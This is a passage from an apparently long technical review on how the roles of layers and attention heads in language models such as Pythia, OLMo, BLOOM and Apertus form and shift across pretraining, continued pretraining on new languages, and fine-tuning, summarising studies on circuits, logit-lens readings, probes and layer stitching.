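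*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long the division lasts once it exists. The study estimates how many independent directions the activations vary in around each point, and tests how well features of the text, such as its length and punctuation, predict that number. In Apertus, the number was most predictable in the middle layer at all seven checkpoints, including the earliest available. In Pythia, this pattern emerged across checkpoints.

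### Heads change jobs while the algorithm stays

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and MLPs that can do a task almost as well as the full model, even when every other component receives activations from a misleading prompt. Tigges and colleagues carried out the first long study of how circuits develop, following them in Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens. The earlier studies they compare theirs with covered 50 million or fewer. At each of 154 checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

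Their best-understood task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Pythia-160M does this in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. "S-inhibition" heads use this to steer attention away from John, the subject of the sentence.
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while "copy suppression" heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

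The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. One head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another task, completing a date range with a later year, depends partly on successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday" or 11 into 12. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training. At the same time, a head in layer 11, the model's last layer, showed more of it. Performance on both tasks remained steady throughout.

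To check whether the three steps themselves had changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They divided this by the fall from disabling every component that could have supplied the same input. The resulting shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In every model tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares stayed stable after the circuit had formed and did not jump when individual heads dropped out.

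This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, though it covers only one simple task. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the final checkpoint and then looked for it in earlier ones. With a share of 50%, the model may also reach the same answer in other ways. They didn't repeat the test for the date task. The successor role moved from the middle of the network to its last layer, so the depth at which the model does this work may have changed along with the head.

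Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models were generally more stable. These circuits overlapped more with their earlier versions, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either version, and the overlap fluctuated less. Even so, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably late in training.

Other studies have found similar handovers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks the heads that use neighbouring words to work out the meaning of an ambiguous noun. Some of these heads were influential early in pretraining but lost influence as other heads took over, sometimes in the same layer.

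A head can also take on a more advanced role during pretraining. Function-vector heads, which extract the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt, often start as induction heads, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Their induction scores decline as their function-vector scores rise. The study found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

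### Counting role switches in OLMo

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) counted role changes across all of OLMo-7B. They used 40 checkpoints, from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model at about 2.7 trillion. At each one, they traced which of the 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs contributed to each token in sentences stating 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada.

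The heads were sorted by how widely they contributed. A "general" head contributes to more than 10% of all tokens, averaged over facts. A head below this threshold can still count as specialised if it passes 10% on a narrower set: the tokens naming the subject and answer, the answers for one type of fact, or the answer to a single fact. All other heads count as inactive.

The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of the total. General heads kept their role most consistently, and heads specialised for single facts changed the most. Of the heads that had this single-fact role at the 838-billion-token checkpoint or in the final model, only about a fifth had it in both. Hakimi and colleagues stress how low this overlap is for neighbouring checkpoints, but almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two.

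By contrast, the model learned the facts fairly early, first reaching 80% accuracy at roughly 105 billion tokens for facts about places and 290 billion for facts about people. Many heads therefore changed roles after the model could give the right answers.

The 10% threshold probably inflates the number of switches. A head that contributes to 9% of the tokens at one checkpoint and 11% at the next changes category, even though its behaviour is almost the same. The categories also describe how widely a head contributes, whereas Tigges and colleagues' categories describe the operation it performs, so a head could keep copying names throughout and still move from "general" to "specialised".

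The MLPs looked steadier. Most were general throughout, and those that specialised tended to become general again. But Hakimi and colleagues used a much higher threshold for MLPs (90%) and treated each MLP as a single unit, although it contains thousands of neurons. They warn that both choices may exaggerate how general the MLPs are.

### Which depths settle first

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tracked each layer of Pythia-410M from the first training step to the last. They measured how evenly the vectors for a text's tokens spread over different directions, and how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next turns. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase of training. The middle layers changed most, with their vectors spreading less evenly and the path turning less sharply as training went on.

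A large change can happen early, so this doesn't show that the middle layers settle last. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) suggests that the layers nearest the output settle last. It describes each layer by a dictionary of example activations and compares the dictionary at each checkpoint with the final one. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers stopped changing before training ended, and they did so in the last third of training. After those two, the deeper the layer, the less its dictionary at the second-to-last checkpoint resembled the final one.

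The two results are compatible because a layer's vectors can keep the same spread and smoothness while the particular directions it uses change, which only the dictionaries would show. Both studies agree on the early layers. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) agrees too. It used CKA to compare the layers of Pythia models with their final versions and found that early layers converge first, according to the ITDA study's summary. One likely reason is that any change in an early layer alters the input to all the later ones, which then have to adjust.

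Hakimi and colleagues' results for OLMo-7B look different. Heads in both the early and the late layers switched roles often, while those in layers 10 to 18 were comparatively stable. Their study differs from the others in its model, its narrow focus on facts and its thresholds. It also measures individual heads within layers. Several heads in one layer could swap roles without changing the layer's overall output, so an early layer's role might stay stable even as the roles of its heads change. Testing this would require measuring both individual heads and whole layers on the same checkpoints.

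### Where language identity ends up

Two studies of multilingual models tracked language identity, or how clearly a layer's activations indicate the language of the text, through pretraining. They disagree about where it ends up.

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained a linear probe on each layer of BLOOM-560M to identify a sentence's language from the activation at one random token. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the probes worked well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was only 57% at the first layer. It rose up to layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then climbed back to its earlier level. By then, language was hardest to identify near the input and in the middle layers, and easiest near the output.

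*Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (De Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, 2025) examined XLM-R with a test that needs no trained probe. For example, the test compares the average activation for an English sentence about the weather with those for an English sentence about groceries and its French translation. The model scores a point if the weather sentence is closer to the English groceries sentence than to the French one, so a score above chance shows that the activations reflect language. Early in training, scores were high at most layers. Later, language identity became concentrated in the lower layers, with another rise at the last layer.

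The results therefore conflict most clearly on the layers nearest the input, where language identity ends up weak in BLOOM and strong in XLM-R. The different measures could explain this. A trained probe can find language identity along a single direction, even if that direction contributes little to the overall distances used in de Seyssel and colleagues' test. Their test also averages over a sentence, which combines clues that a single token may lack.

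But Riemenschneider and Frank also ran their single-token probe on the finished XLM-R and on mBERT, a similar model. In both, accuracy was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. This roughly matches what de Seyssel and colleagues found in XLM-R with the other measure. BLOOM and XLM-R therefore differ even on the same measure, so the choice of measure can't be the main explanation.

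The type of model is a more likely explanation. XLM-R and mBERT are encoders, which learn to predict missing words from the text on both sides. BLOOM is a decoder, which predicts the next token from the preceding text. Riemenschneider and Frank also found weak early layers in a larger BLOOM model and in a small decoder of their own, so the pattern isn't limited to one model. But neither team applied the distance test to a decoder, and the models differ in their languages and training data.

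At step 1,000, BLOOM's first layer contained clear information about the text's language, even though the model, as a decoder, could use only the preceding text. That limit alone therefore doesn't explain why the language was harder to identify from the first layer later. Something in the later training removed the information or made it harder to read.

Despite the conflict, both models started with language identity spread fairly evenly over their layers and lost much of it in the middle layers. The decoder results are more relevant to a monitor that has to work in several languages, since most large language models are decoders.

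### Order settles before location

The evidence that training creates the roles is strong. Coordination between layers starts low and grows during training in every model Kim and Lim examined, and Chen and colleagues could make a specific role form earlier or later by changing the training text.

There is less evidence about whether the order of work settles before its location, but most of it suggests that it does. In BLOOM-560M, Riemenschneider and Frank found the 500 neurons that best signalled each of 200 concepts, such as earthquakes or joy. At step 1,000, these neurons were concentrated in the first layer, where shared words are enough to recognise a concept. By step 100,000, they had spread out, with two peaks deeper in the network, and this distribution barely changed over the next 300,000 steps. In Pythia, the steps for identifying the indirect object were also stable, although the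 heads performing them changed. In OLMo-7B, many heads changed roles after 838 billion tokens.

Part of this contrast may come from the level of detail. A stage that spans ten layers stays the same when heads change places within those layers, so a coarse description will nearly always look more stable than a fine one. No study here measured both stages and heads in the same model on the same scale. The models are also small by current standards. The successor head's move from layer 5 to layer 11 shows that a specific function can shift by many layers. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) reports another such shift in a next-token model. Late in training, combining known parts in new ways became concentrated in the first layer, even as the model got better at unfamiliar combinations.

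How a model encodes a concept can change during pretraining too. Riemenschneider and Frank took the neurons that best signalled "earthquake" in Spanish text, fixed them at the values they typically had when the concept was present, and let BLOOM-560M write freely. At step 10,000 the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish, but at step 400,000, with neurons chosen in the same way, it wrote about them in English. Across the 200 concepts tested, neurons chosen from Spanish text produced mostly Spanish at the earlier checkpoint and mostly English at the later one. The neurons for a concept were at first tied to one language, and further training made them much less language-specific.

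## Does continued pretraining on new data move the roles?

Continued pretraining probably preserves the order of processing steps across a model's layers. In the studies that tracked layers during continued pretraining, the clearest changes were near the output. There is much less evidence about whether the steps move to different layers or whether the layers encode information differently, because most studies fit a new probe to each checkpoint or average over the layers.

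The effect may also depend on whether the new data is more selective text, another language or a specialised domain such as medicine.

### Midtraining and longer contexts

The Olmo 3 models went through a midtraining stage aimed at skills such as mathematics, code and reasoning, then a stage that extended their context to about 65,000 tokens (*Olmo 3*). Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained fresh linear probes on checkpoints from these stages to tell true statements from false ones. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the military someone served in. Probe error is 1 − AUC.

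| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model, after context extension | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining but cut the 7B model's error by 30%. The context extension barely changed it.

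The statements are facts from Wikidata, so a lower error could mean that the model had learned more facts, that it represented truth more clearly, or both. It doesn't show that any layer's role changed. Wu and Wei also chose the probe's layer and fitted its weights anew each time, so we can't tell from the error alone whether the best layer or the direction changed. In seven finished Qwen2.5 models with 24 to 80 layers, the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through. This makes a large shift during a short midtraining run less likely, though the best layer could still move by a few layers.

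In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) measured how far apart a model's activations are for knowledge questions, such as anatomy, and reasoning questions, such as formal logic. At each layer, they divided the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance within the groups. For the chatbot whose calm and angry messages form round clouds, this ratio would be 2² / (2 + 2) = 1.

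Averaged over all layers, the residual stream's ratio in Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.275 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.156 at the last, although it rose during midtraining. In Apertus 8B, whose checkpoints cover only pretraining, the ratio rose from 0.252 to 0.323, with a dip between the third and fourth stages. Both models became more accurate on both kinds of question, so improving accuracy doesn't by itself determine whether the ratio rises or falls.

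The ratio can fall without the groups becoming harder to separate. If the chatbot's clouds have a standard deviation of 3 at right angles to the anger axis, the ratio drops to 4/20 = 0.2, but a newly trained probe works as well as before. In Olmo 3, a linear probe's score rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.85. Averaging over layers also hides where the separation occurs. If it moved from layer 10 to layer 20, the average would stay the same.

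The ratio may largely reflect vocabulary. In five finished models, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad found that a classifier given only the prompt's text distinguished the two groups nearly as well as one given the activations. The layer where the groups were most separated also changed with the set of questions, so even a single checkpoint had no fixed "reasoning layer" to follow through training.

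Timing within midtraining also matters. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) examined how OLMo 2 1B's activations group different uses of words such as "break" and "run". While the learning rate was high, the groupings differed from those at the end of pretraining, but they converged as the rate fell to zero. A checkpoint from halfway through midtraining may therefore differ from the finished model in misleading ways. The study compared layers with one another only in the finished model, so it doesn't show which layers caused the temporary divergence.

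The released model may also differ from every training checkpoint. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B and 13B are each merged from several midtraining runs. Ashoff and Rodu describe the 1B model as an average too, but *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* treats it as unmerged.

Context extension could plausibly affect the early layers, because it often rescales the rotary position encoding, and Busigin and Pinter found that the depth of detokenization varies with the type of position encoding. The Olmo 3 measurements show only that a truth probe works about as well after the extension as before it, and don't test whether the early layers changed.

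### English in the middle layers

Research on new languages has focused on which language the middle layers seem to work in. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English. In one test, they gave it four French words with their Chinese translations and a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur", and applied the logit lens at every layer.

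In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for flower nor the English "flower" had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, even though the task contained no English. The Chinese word later became more probable than the English one, and its probability rose steeply in the last five layers. The 7B, 13B and 70B models all showed this pattern.

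Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to those of other languages. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back.

If that closeness comes from the training data, training on another language should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 13B with Swallow, a version further trained on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Llama 2's middle layers favoured English, while Swallow's also gave Japanese a noticeable probability. Swallow's middle layers also gave Japanese some probability on French and Chinese tasks, though usually less than English. In both models, the target language dominated in the final layers.

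So the order of work stayed the same, but the intermediate predictions changed. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Swallow has a vocabulary of 43,176 tokens and Llama 2 has 32,000. Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a word that takes fewer tokens in the larger vocabulary could look more probable for that reason alone.

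### Is the latent language an artefact?

A more basic problem with the logit lens is that its reading depends on the output matrix as well as the layer. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The first represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the language of the text, with Chinese near 1 and English near −1. The output matrix assigns (1, 0) to the English word for flower and (0.5, 1) to the Chinese word.

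At a middle layer, a Chinese prompt produces the stream (4, 1). The English word scores 4 and the Chinese word scores 3, so the logit lens shows the English word. But a classifier that reads the second coordinate identifies the text as Chinese. Later layers raise that coordinate to 3, which raises the Chinese word's score to 5, while the English word's score stays at 4.

Now suppose that training on more Chinese changes only the output vector for the Chinese word, from (0.5, 1) to (0.8, 1). The Chinese word then scores 4.2 at the same middle layer. The logit lens would make the layer appear to have switched from English to Chinese, although its activations had not changed.

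In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared both kinds of measurement on real models. Their geometric probe fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's activations at each layer, then estimates which distribution a new activation came from. They compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first uses a learned mapping to translate each layer's activations into the final layer's format.

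The methods often disagreed. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the geometric probe did, particularly between 50% and 75% of the depth. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, but this result is inconclusive because training a lens to predict the final layer may remove the signs of English one is looking for.

The English reading therefore partly reflects the choice of probe. It still shows that the model's middle activations line up better with English output vectors than with those of other languages. But it is weak evidence that the model first forms an English answer, and Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that it does. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe comes closest to the model's own computation, because there is no known correct answer to compare with and they didn't intervene on the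 activations.

Across pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, most of the change was in the last quarter of the layers. The geometric and decoding probes rarely agreed at any point. Those last layers may be a good place to look for an effect of adding a language, although these checkpoints don't isolate that effect.

### Adding a language to the same model

Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *OpenSeal*, provide the closest before-and-after evidence. They trained OLMo 2 7B, originally an English model, on 34.7 billion tokens covering ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese. A quarter of the data was a replay of earlier English material, to limit forgetting. One run used pairs of translated sentences, and the other used separate texts in each language. (Some developers insert new layers before such training, but this model kept its original 32.)

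They applied the logit lens to successive checkpoints on a Chinese task in which the model fills in a missing word. Below layer 20, neither language had meaningful probability. At layer 24, English was more probable than Chinese throughout training in both runs, and deeper layers moved towards Chinese. The runs differed mainly around layer 30, where Chinese overtook English early and abruptly with separate texts, but gradually and only late in training with translated pairs.

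The order therefore stayed the same in both runs, with English before Chinese, but the data affected when the layers near the output switched. The model that kept more English in these layers also translated better out of English, scoring 31.1 against 24.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, so more of the new language in the intermediate readings doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

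Training can strengthen the English phase. *Getting More from Less* found more English in Mistral-7B's intermediate predictions for Chinese, Japanese and Russian prompts after the model was trained to translate Swahili and Hindi into English. By contrast, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onwards in CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese. But Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the study could not reliably distinguish the two languages.

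The output matrix also changes between checkpoints, which is a problem for all these logit-lens results. One could test for this by reading the new checkpoint's activations through the old output matrix, and the old activations through the new one. If the apparent switch depends on which matrix is used, and not on which checkpoint the activations come from, the layer itself may not have changed.

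In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't rely on the output matrix. They trained 12-layer models on different mixtures of five languages, broke the MLPs' activity into features, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the languages. The most widely shared features were in the middle layers, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the data. A model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6.

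This is good evidence that shared middle layers don't depend on English. There is also causal evidence for the role of the last layers, because Harrasse and colleagues could replace one output language with another by changing a small set of features there. Fine-tuning on a language the model was weaker in strengthened both the late features that had responded only faintly and their links to other features.

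A new language may also require more processing in the early layers. In these models, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and layers up to layer 3 recombined them. This detokenization would still come first, but it could use more of the network for the new language than for English.

### English after German or Finnish

In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on English and then on either German or Finnish, without replaying any English. To see how this affected the model's English, they used cosine similarity to compare its activations for 20 English sentences with those of the English-only model.

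| Part of the model | After German | After Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| First layer | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Unlike CKA, cosine similarity falls when activations rotate, so it can show whether the encoding has changed. At first sight, the layers kept their English encoding while the embeddings lost theirs. A monitor reading the embeddings would have become unreliable, while one reading the second layer might have kept working.

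However, similarity can also be high because all activations share one large component, regardless of what the sentences mean. The German and Finnish sentences grew more similar to their own English-only baselines as training on those languages continued, which fits that explanation. Benymon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how spread out the activations were or use scrambled sentences as a control.

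The model had only two layers and trained on English for 70 update steps, so it can't have developed anything like the stages of a large model. Each condition also had only one training run. The collapse in the embeddings is a reason to check the input side of larger models after a change of language, but it is weak evidence of what will happen there.

### New domains

The evidence is thinnest for training on a new domain, such as law or medicine. Midtraining is similar because it adds a lot of mathematics and code, but the Olmo 3 measurements don't separate the effects of these subjects from those of the other data. Billa's results for Pythia-160M also showed that the layers near the output don't always change most.

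Bayazit and colleagues found that their language measurements changed across the layers in much the same way whether the questions came from science or the humanities. This suggests that a model doesn't need to order its processing differently for each subject. But they varied the subject of the prompts, not of the training data, so the result can't show how continued pretraining on medical journals, for example, would affect the layers' roles.

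The most direct test would ablate each layer before and after the domain training, using the same questions, and then patch activations between the two checkpoints. None of these studies of OLMo, Apertus or multilingual models did this for a new domain, so they don't show whether medical knowledge, for example, comes to depend on different layers.

Such a test would have to allow for the model's improvement. Suppose that, on four-option medical questions, ablating layer 12 lowers accuracy from 40% to 35% before continued pretraining and from 70% to 55% afterwards. The drop triples, but so does the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which rises from 15 to 45 points. Ablating the layer removes a third of that margin both times, so the larger drop would not be evidence that the layer's role had grown.

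## Which layers does fine-tuning change, and where does the change begin?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations most in the layers nearest the output, but the weights responsible for a change in behaviour can be in much earlier layers. In the two models where this has been traced most closely, these weights were in the early layers for one kind of judgment and in the middle layers for another.

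### More change towards the output

The broadest evidence comes from Billa, who did 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers, and the other two, Mamba and RWKV, process text without attention. Billa used Procrustes distance to measure how much fine-tuning changed the activations at seven depths, then fitted a straight line to the seven results. A positive slope means the change grows towards the output.

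In the main experiment, the slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary weight updates and close to zero in the other. Some of these runs favoured the upper layers because Billa had frozen the lower half of the network or given lower layers smaller learning rates. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate.

A positive slope doesn't always mean that the last layer changed most. SimCSE, one of Billa's training methods, teaches a model to produce similar vectors for two noisy encodings of the same sentence and to keep different sentences apart. In Pythia-160M, it produced a Procrustes distance of 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 through the middle and 0.57 at the last layer. The line sloped upwards only because the distance near the input was so small. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, the distance after next-token training stayed below 0.15 through the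 first 90% of the depth, then jumped to 0.80 at the last layer.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with more ordinary tasks. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained four models, the largest of them Llama 2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). The activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA fell most at the third-to-last layer, and the layer-by-layer profile was nearly identical across three training runs with different random seeds.

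Researchers first noticed the pattern in BERT, an older encoder model. Merchant and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuning changed its later layers more than its earlier ones. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), Phang, Liu and Bowman found that they could discard the top few layers of fine-tuned relatives of BERT without hurting performance. According to Billa's summary, Durrani and colleagues found in 2021 that linguistic knowledge was spread across the network before fine-tuning but was mainly in the lower layers afterwards.

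### Equal-sized updates

Training computes the error at the output and passes it back through the layers, and the layers closest to the output often receive the largest updates. So the slope might reflect only the size of the updates. To test this, Billa repeated the training with the same relative weight change in every layer at every step.

| Model | Slope with next-token training, ordinary → equal updates | Slope with SimCSE, ordinary → equal updates |
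|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.33 → −0.23 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.85 → −0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.42 → −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

With next-token training, the slope remained in three of the four models. With SimCSE, it disappeared or reversed in all four of those models but remained in BERT. The size of the updates therefore explains part of the usual pattern, and how large a part depends on the model and what it is trained to do.

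Billa links the differences between models to the design of their layers. Attention and the MLP run one after the other in OPT, GPT-2 and BERT, but in parallel, reading the same vector, in Pythia and CodeGen. The sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training method, while the parallel models kept a clear positive slope in only 2 of 8.

This explanation looks weaker at larger sizes. With equal updates and next-token training, the slope was 0.10 in OPT-1.3B and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B, so the order of the two families reversed. The models also differ in training data and tokenizers. The collapse in Pythia-160M may be due more to that small model than to parallel layers in general.

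A better explanation for the SimCSE results is that the equal-update control scrambled the early layers, which made the slope disappear. In next-token models, SimCSE sends almost no training signal to these layers, so ordinary training hardly moves them. Equal updates force them to take full-sized steps anyway, mostly in directions set by noise. At 10% of the depth in OPT-125M, the Procrustes distance rose from 0.009 to 1.19, where the maximum is 1.41.

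A slope that remains after this control doesn't prove that late layers are naturally more changeable, because the control equalises the size of each step but not the total distance a layer moves. Ten thousand equal steps in one direction take a layer about 100 times as far as ten thousand in random directions, so a layer with a consistent training signal still moves much further than one without.

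### Instruction tuning from 1B to 32B

Billa's experiments did not include instruction tuning, the kind of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that turns a base model into an assistant. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

In the 32B model, CKA between the two checkpoints stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the end. The distance between the average activations was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 in the final layer. Part of that jump is probably because vectors are longer in late layers, which the measure doesn't correct for.

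Despite these differences, activations changed with depth in almost the same way in the base and SFT checkpoints. They changed sharply between the embedding and the first layer, then kept a fairly steady geometry through the middle of the network. In roughly the last 20% of the layers, they became concentrated in a few directions and grew much larger. This suggests that SFT kept the layers' roles in the same order, although layers with similar geometry could still process their inputs differently.

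Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to see where the weights changed. In the 13B model, the change in the attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. They measured the absolute change, not the change relative to the size of the weights, and they left out the MLPs.

Zhao and colleagues then exchanged blocks of layers between the base and SFT checkpoints. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.001, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, or three questions in a thousand. The researchers see a consistent pattern across models and tests, but these effects are too small to show which layers matter. MMLU may also be a poor test here, because a base model can already answer many of its questions.

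Training only some layers produced larger effects. They divided each model into five equal segments and trained LoRA additions in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with only the second segment from the input trained, compared with 28% with every layer trained. In the 32B model, training the second and third segments together gave 32%, compared with 29% for all layers. Training only the last segment did badly, giving 13.5% in the 1B model, for example, compared with 19% for all layers.

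The best segments differed between model sizes, and picking the best one after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage. Still, the layers whose activations change most in ordinary SFT were not the most useful ones to train for this task. In the 7B model, the best results came from training the layers between 20% and 40% of the depth and freezing those above them. The late layers' activations must have changed too, because the answers improved.

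### How an early change grows

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and some text produces the vector (10, 0) after layer 3. Each of the next six layers leaves the first coordinate alone and increases the second by 50%. Fine-tuning then changes only layer 3, and the same text now produces (10, 1) after that layer.

After layer 3, the old and new vectors are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. By layer 9, the second coordinate has grown by a factor of 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4, and the similarity is only 0.66. The activations differ most at layer 9, although the weights in layers 4 to 9 have not changed.

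Attention can also delay a change. If fine-tuning alters how an early layer processes the words of a question, the activations at the prompt's final token stay the same until attention in a later layer copies that information there. Someone who records activations only at the final token will see the change begin at that later layer.

Li and colleagues checked whether the layers that change most are also the ones that contribute most to the task. In each fine-tuned model, they estimated how much the connections between components contributed to the right answer and kept the 400 highest-scoring ones. They confirmed the choice by corrupting those connections, which harmed performance far more than corrupting 400 random ones. The high-scoring connections were concentrated in certain layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. This comparison doesn't show which weights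 fine-tuning had to change, since a component can be essential before and after fine-tuning without changing.

### Early layers and judgments of authorship

Stitching addresses this more directly, because it tests what the fine-tuned weights do in a model whose other weights are unchanged. Laubrock used it on Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both with 32 layers. SFT made OLMo 2, like Apertus, worse at telling AI-written textbook summaries from human-written ones. The preference and reinforcement learning stages that followed hardly changed the scores.

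The same models became much better at judging negated statements. The table gives d′ for Apertus on both tasks. A d′ of zero means guessing, and a negative value means the model tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order. The highest possible d′ on the negation test is 4.15.

| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | Authorship | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
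| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| Base | SFT | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

The first eight layers determined the authorship score, so SFT had not damaged only the last steps of the judgment. Apertus could still tell the summaries apart when its first eight layers came from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model, but not when the sources were reversed.

The result was similar in OLMo 2, where d′ fell from −0.12 before SFT to −0.50 afterwards. Replacing only the base model's first six layers with those from the SFT model lowered d′ to −0.48. The effect built up gradually, over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. Both attention and the MLPs contributed.

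Some hybrids behave oddly, which makes the exact numbers less trustworthy. For example, the −0.50 in the table is well below the SFT model's own score. On textbook summaries, 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two original checkpoints. This hardly happened on a control task about general facts, so stitching doesn't disrupt these models in general. But the models did well on the control task, and a small disturbance can more easily reorder judgments that are close to guessing.

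The result also held only partly for short chat messages. Putting the base model's first eight layers into the SFT version of Apertus restored the base model's score. But putting the SFT model's first eight layers into the base model had little effect, and reproducing the SFT result took 16 layers. The new weights in the first eight layers were therefore necessary but not sufficient for the change on chats.

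### Middle layers and negated statements

For negated statements, the important weights were in higher layers. As the table shows, Apertus kept its full improvement when its first eight layers came from the base model. Replacing the first 12 cut d′ to 1.33, and replacing the first 16 removed the improvement entirely. Putting the first 12 SFT layers under the base model's upper layers produced the full score.

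OLMo 2 also kept its improvement when its first eight layers came from the base model, and lost it when the first 16 did. In both models, the repair therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16, which lie between a quarter and half of the way through the network. In Apertus, the first eight layers also helped, raising the base model's d′ from −0.87 to 1.21 by themselves.

New probes recovered the right answer from the OLMo 2 base model, as they had from Apertus. Laubrock also took a probe trained on simple statements without "not" and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, it ranked them the wrong way round, as though only the link between city and country counted, which may explain the earlier failure. After SFT, it ranked them correctly.

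Laubrock points out that these results differ from the common view that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers. However, they cover only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only judgments answered in one word. Long answers or new reasoning skills might depend on changes at other depths.

### Which part of the prompt changes

Laubrock's activation patching between the checkpoints also shows which tokens carry the change. Patching every token after layer 8 is equivalent to stitching the models there, so the two methods don't provide independent evidence.

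For authorship, exchanging the activations at the tokens of the textbook summary had no effect on either model's answers from layer 14 onwards, while exchanging those at the question and answer prompt after it generally transferred the change. By the middle of the network, SFT had altered what the model took from the text.

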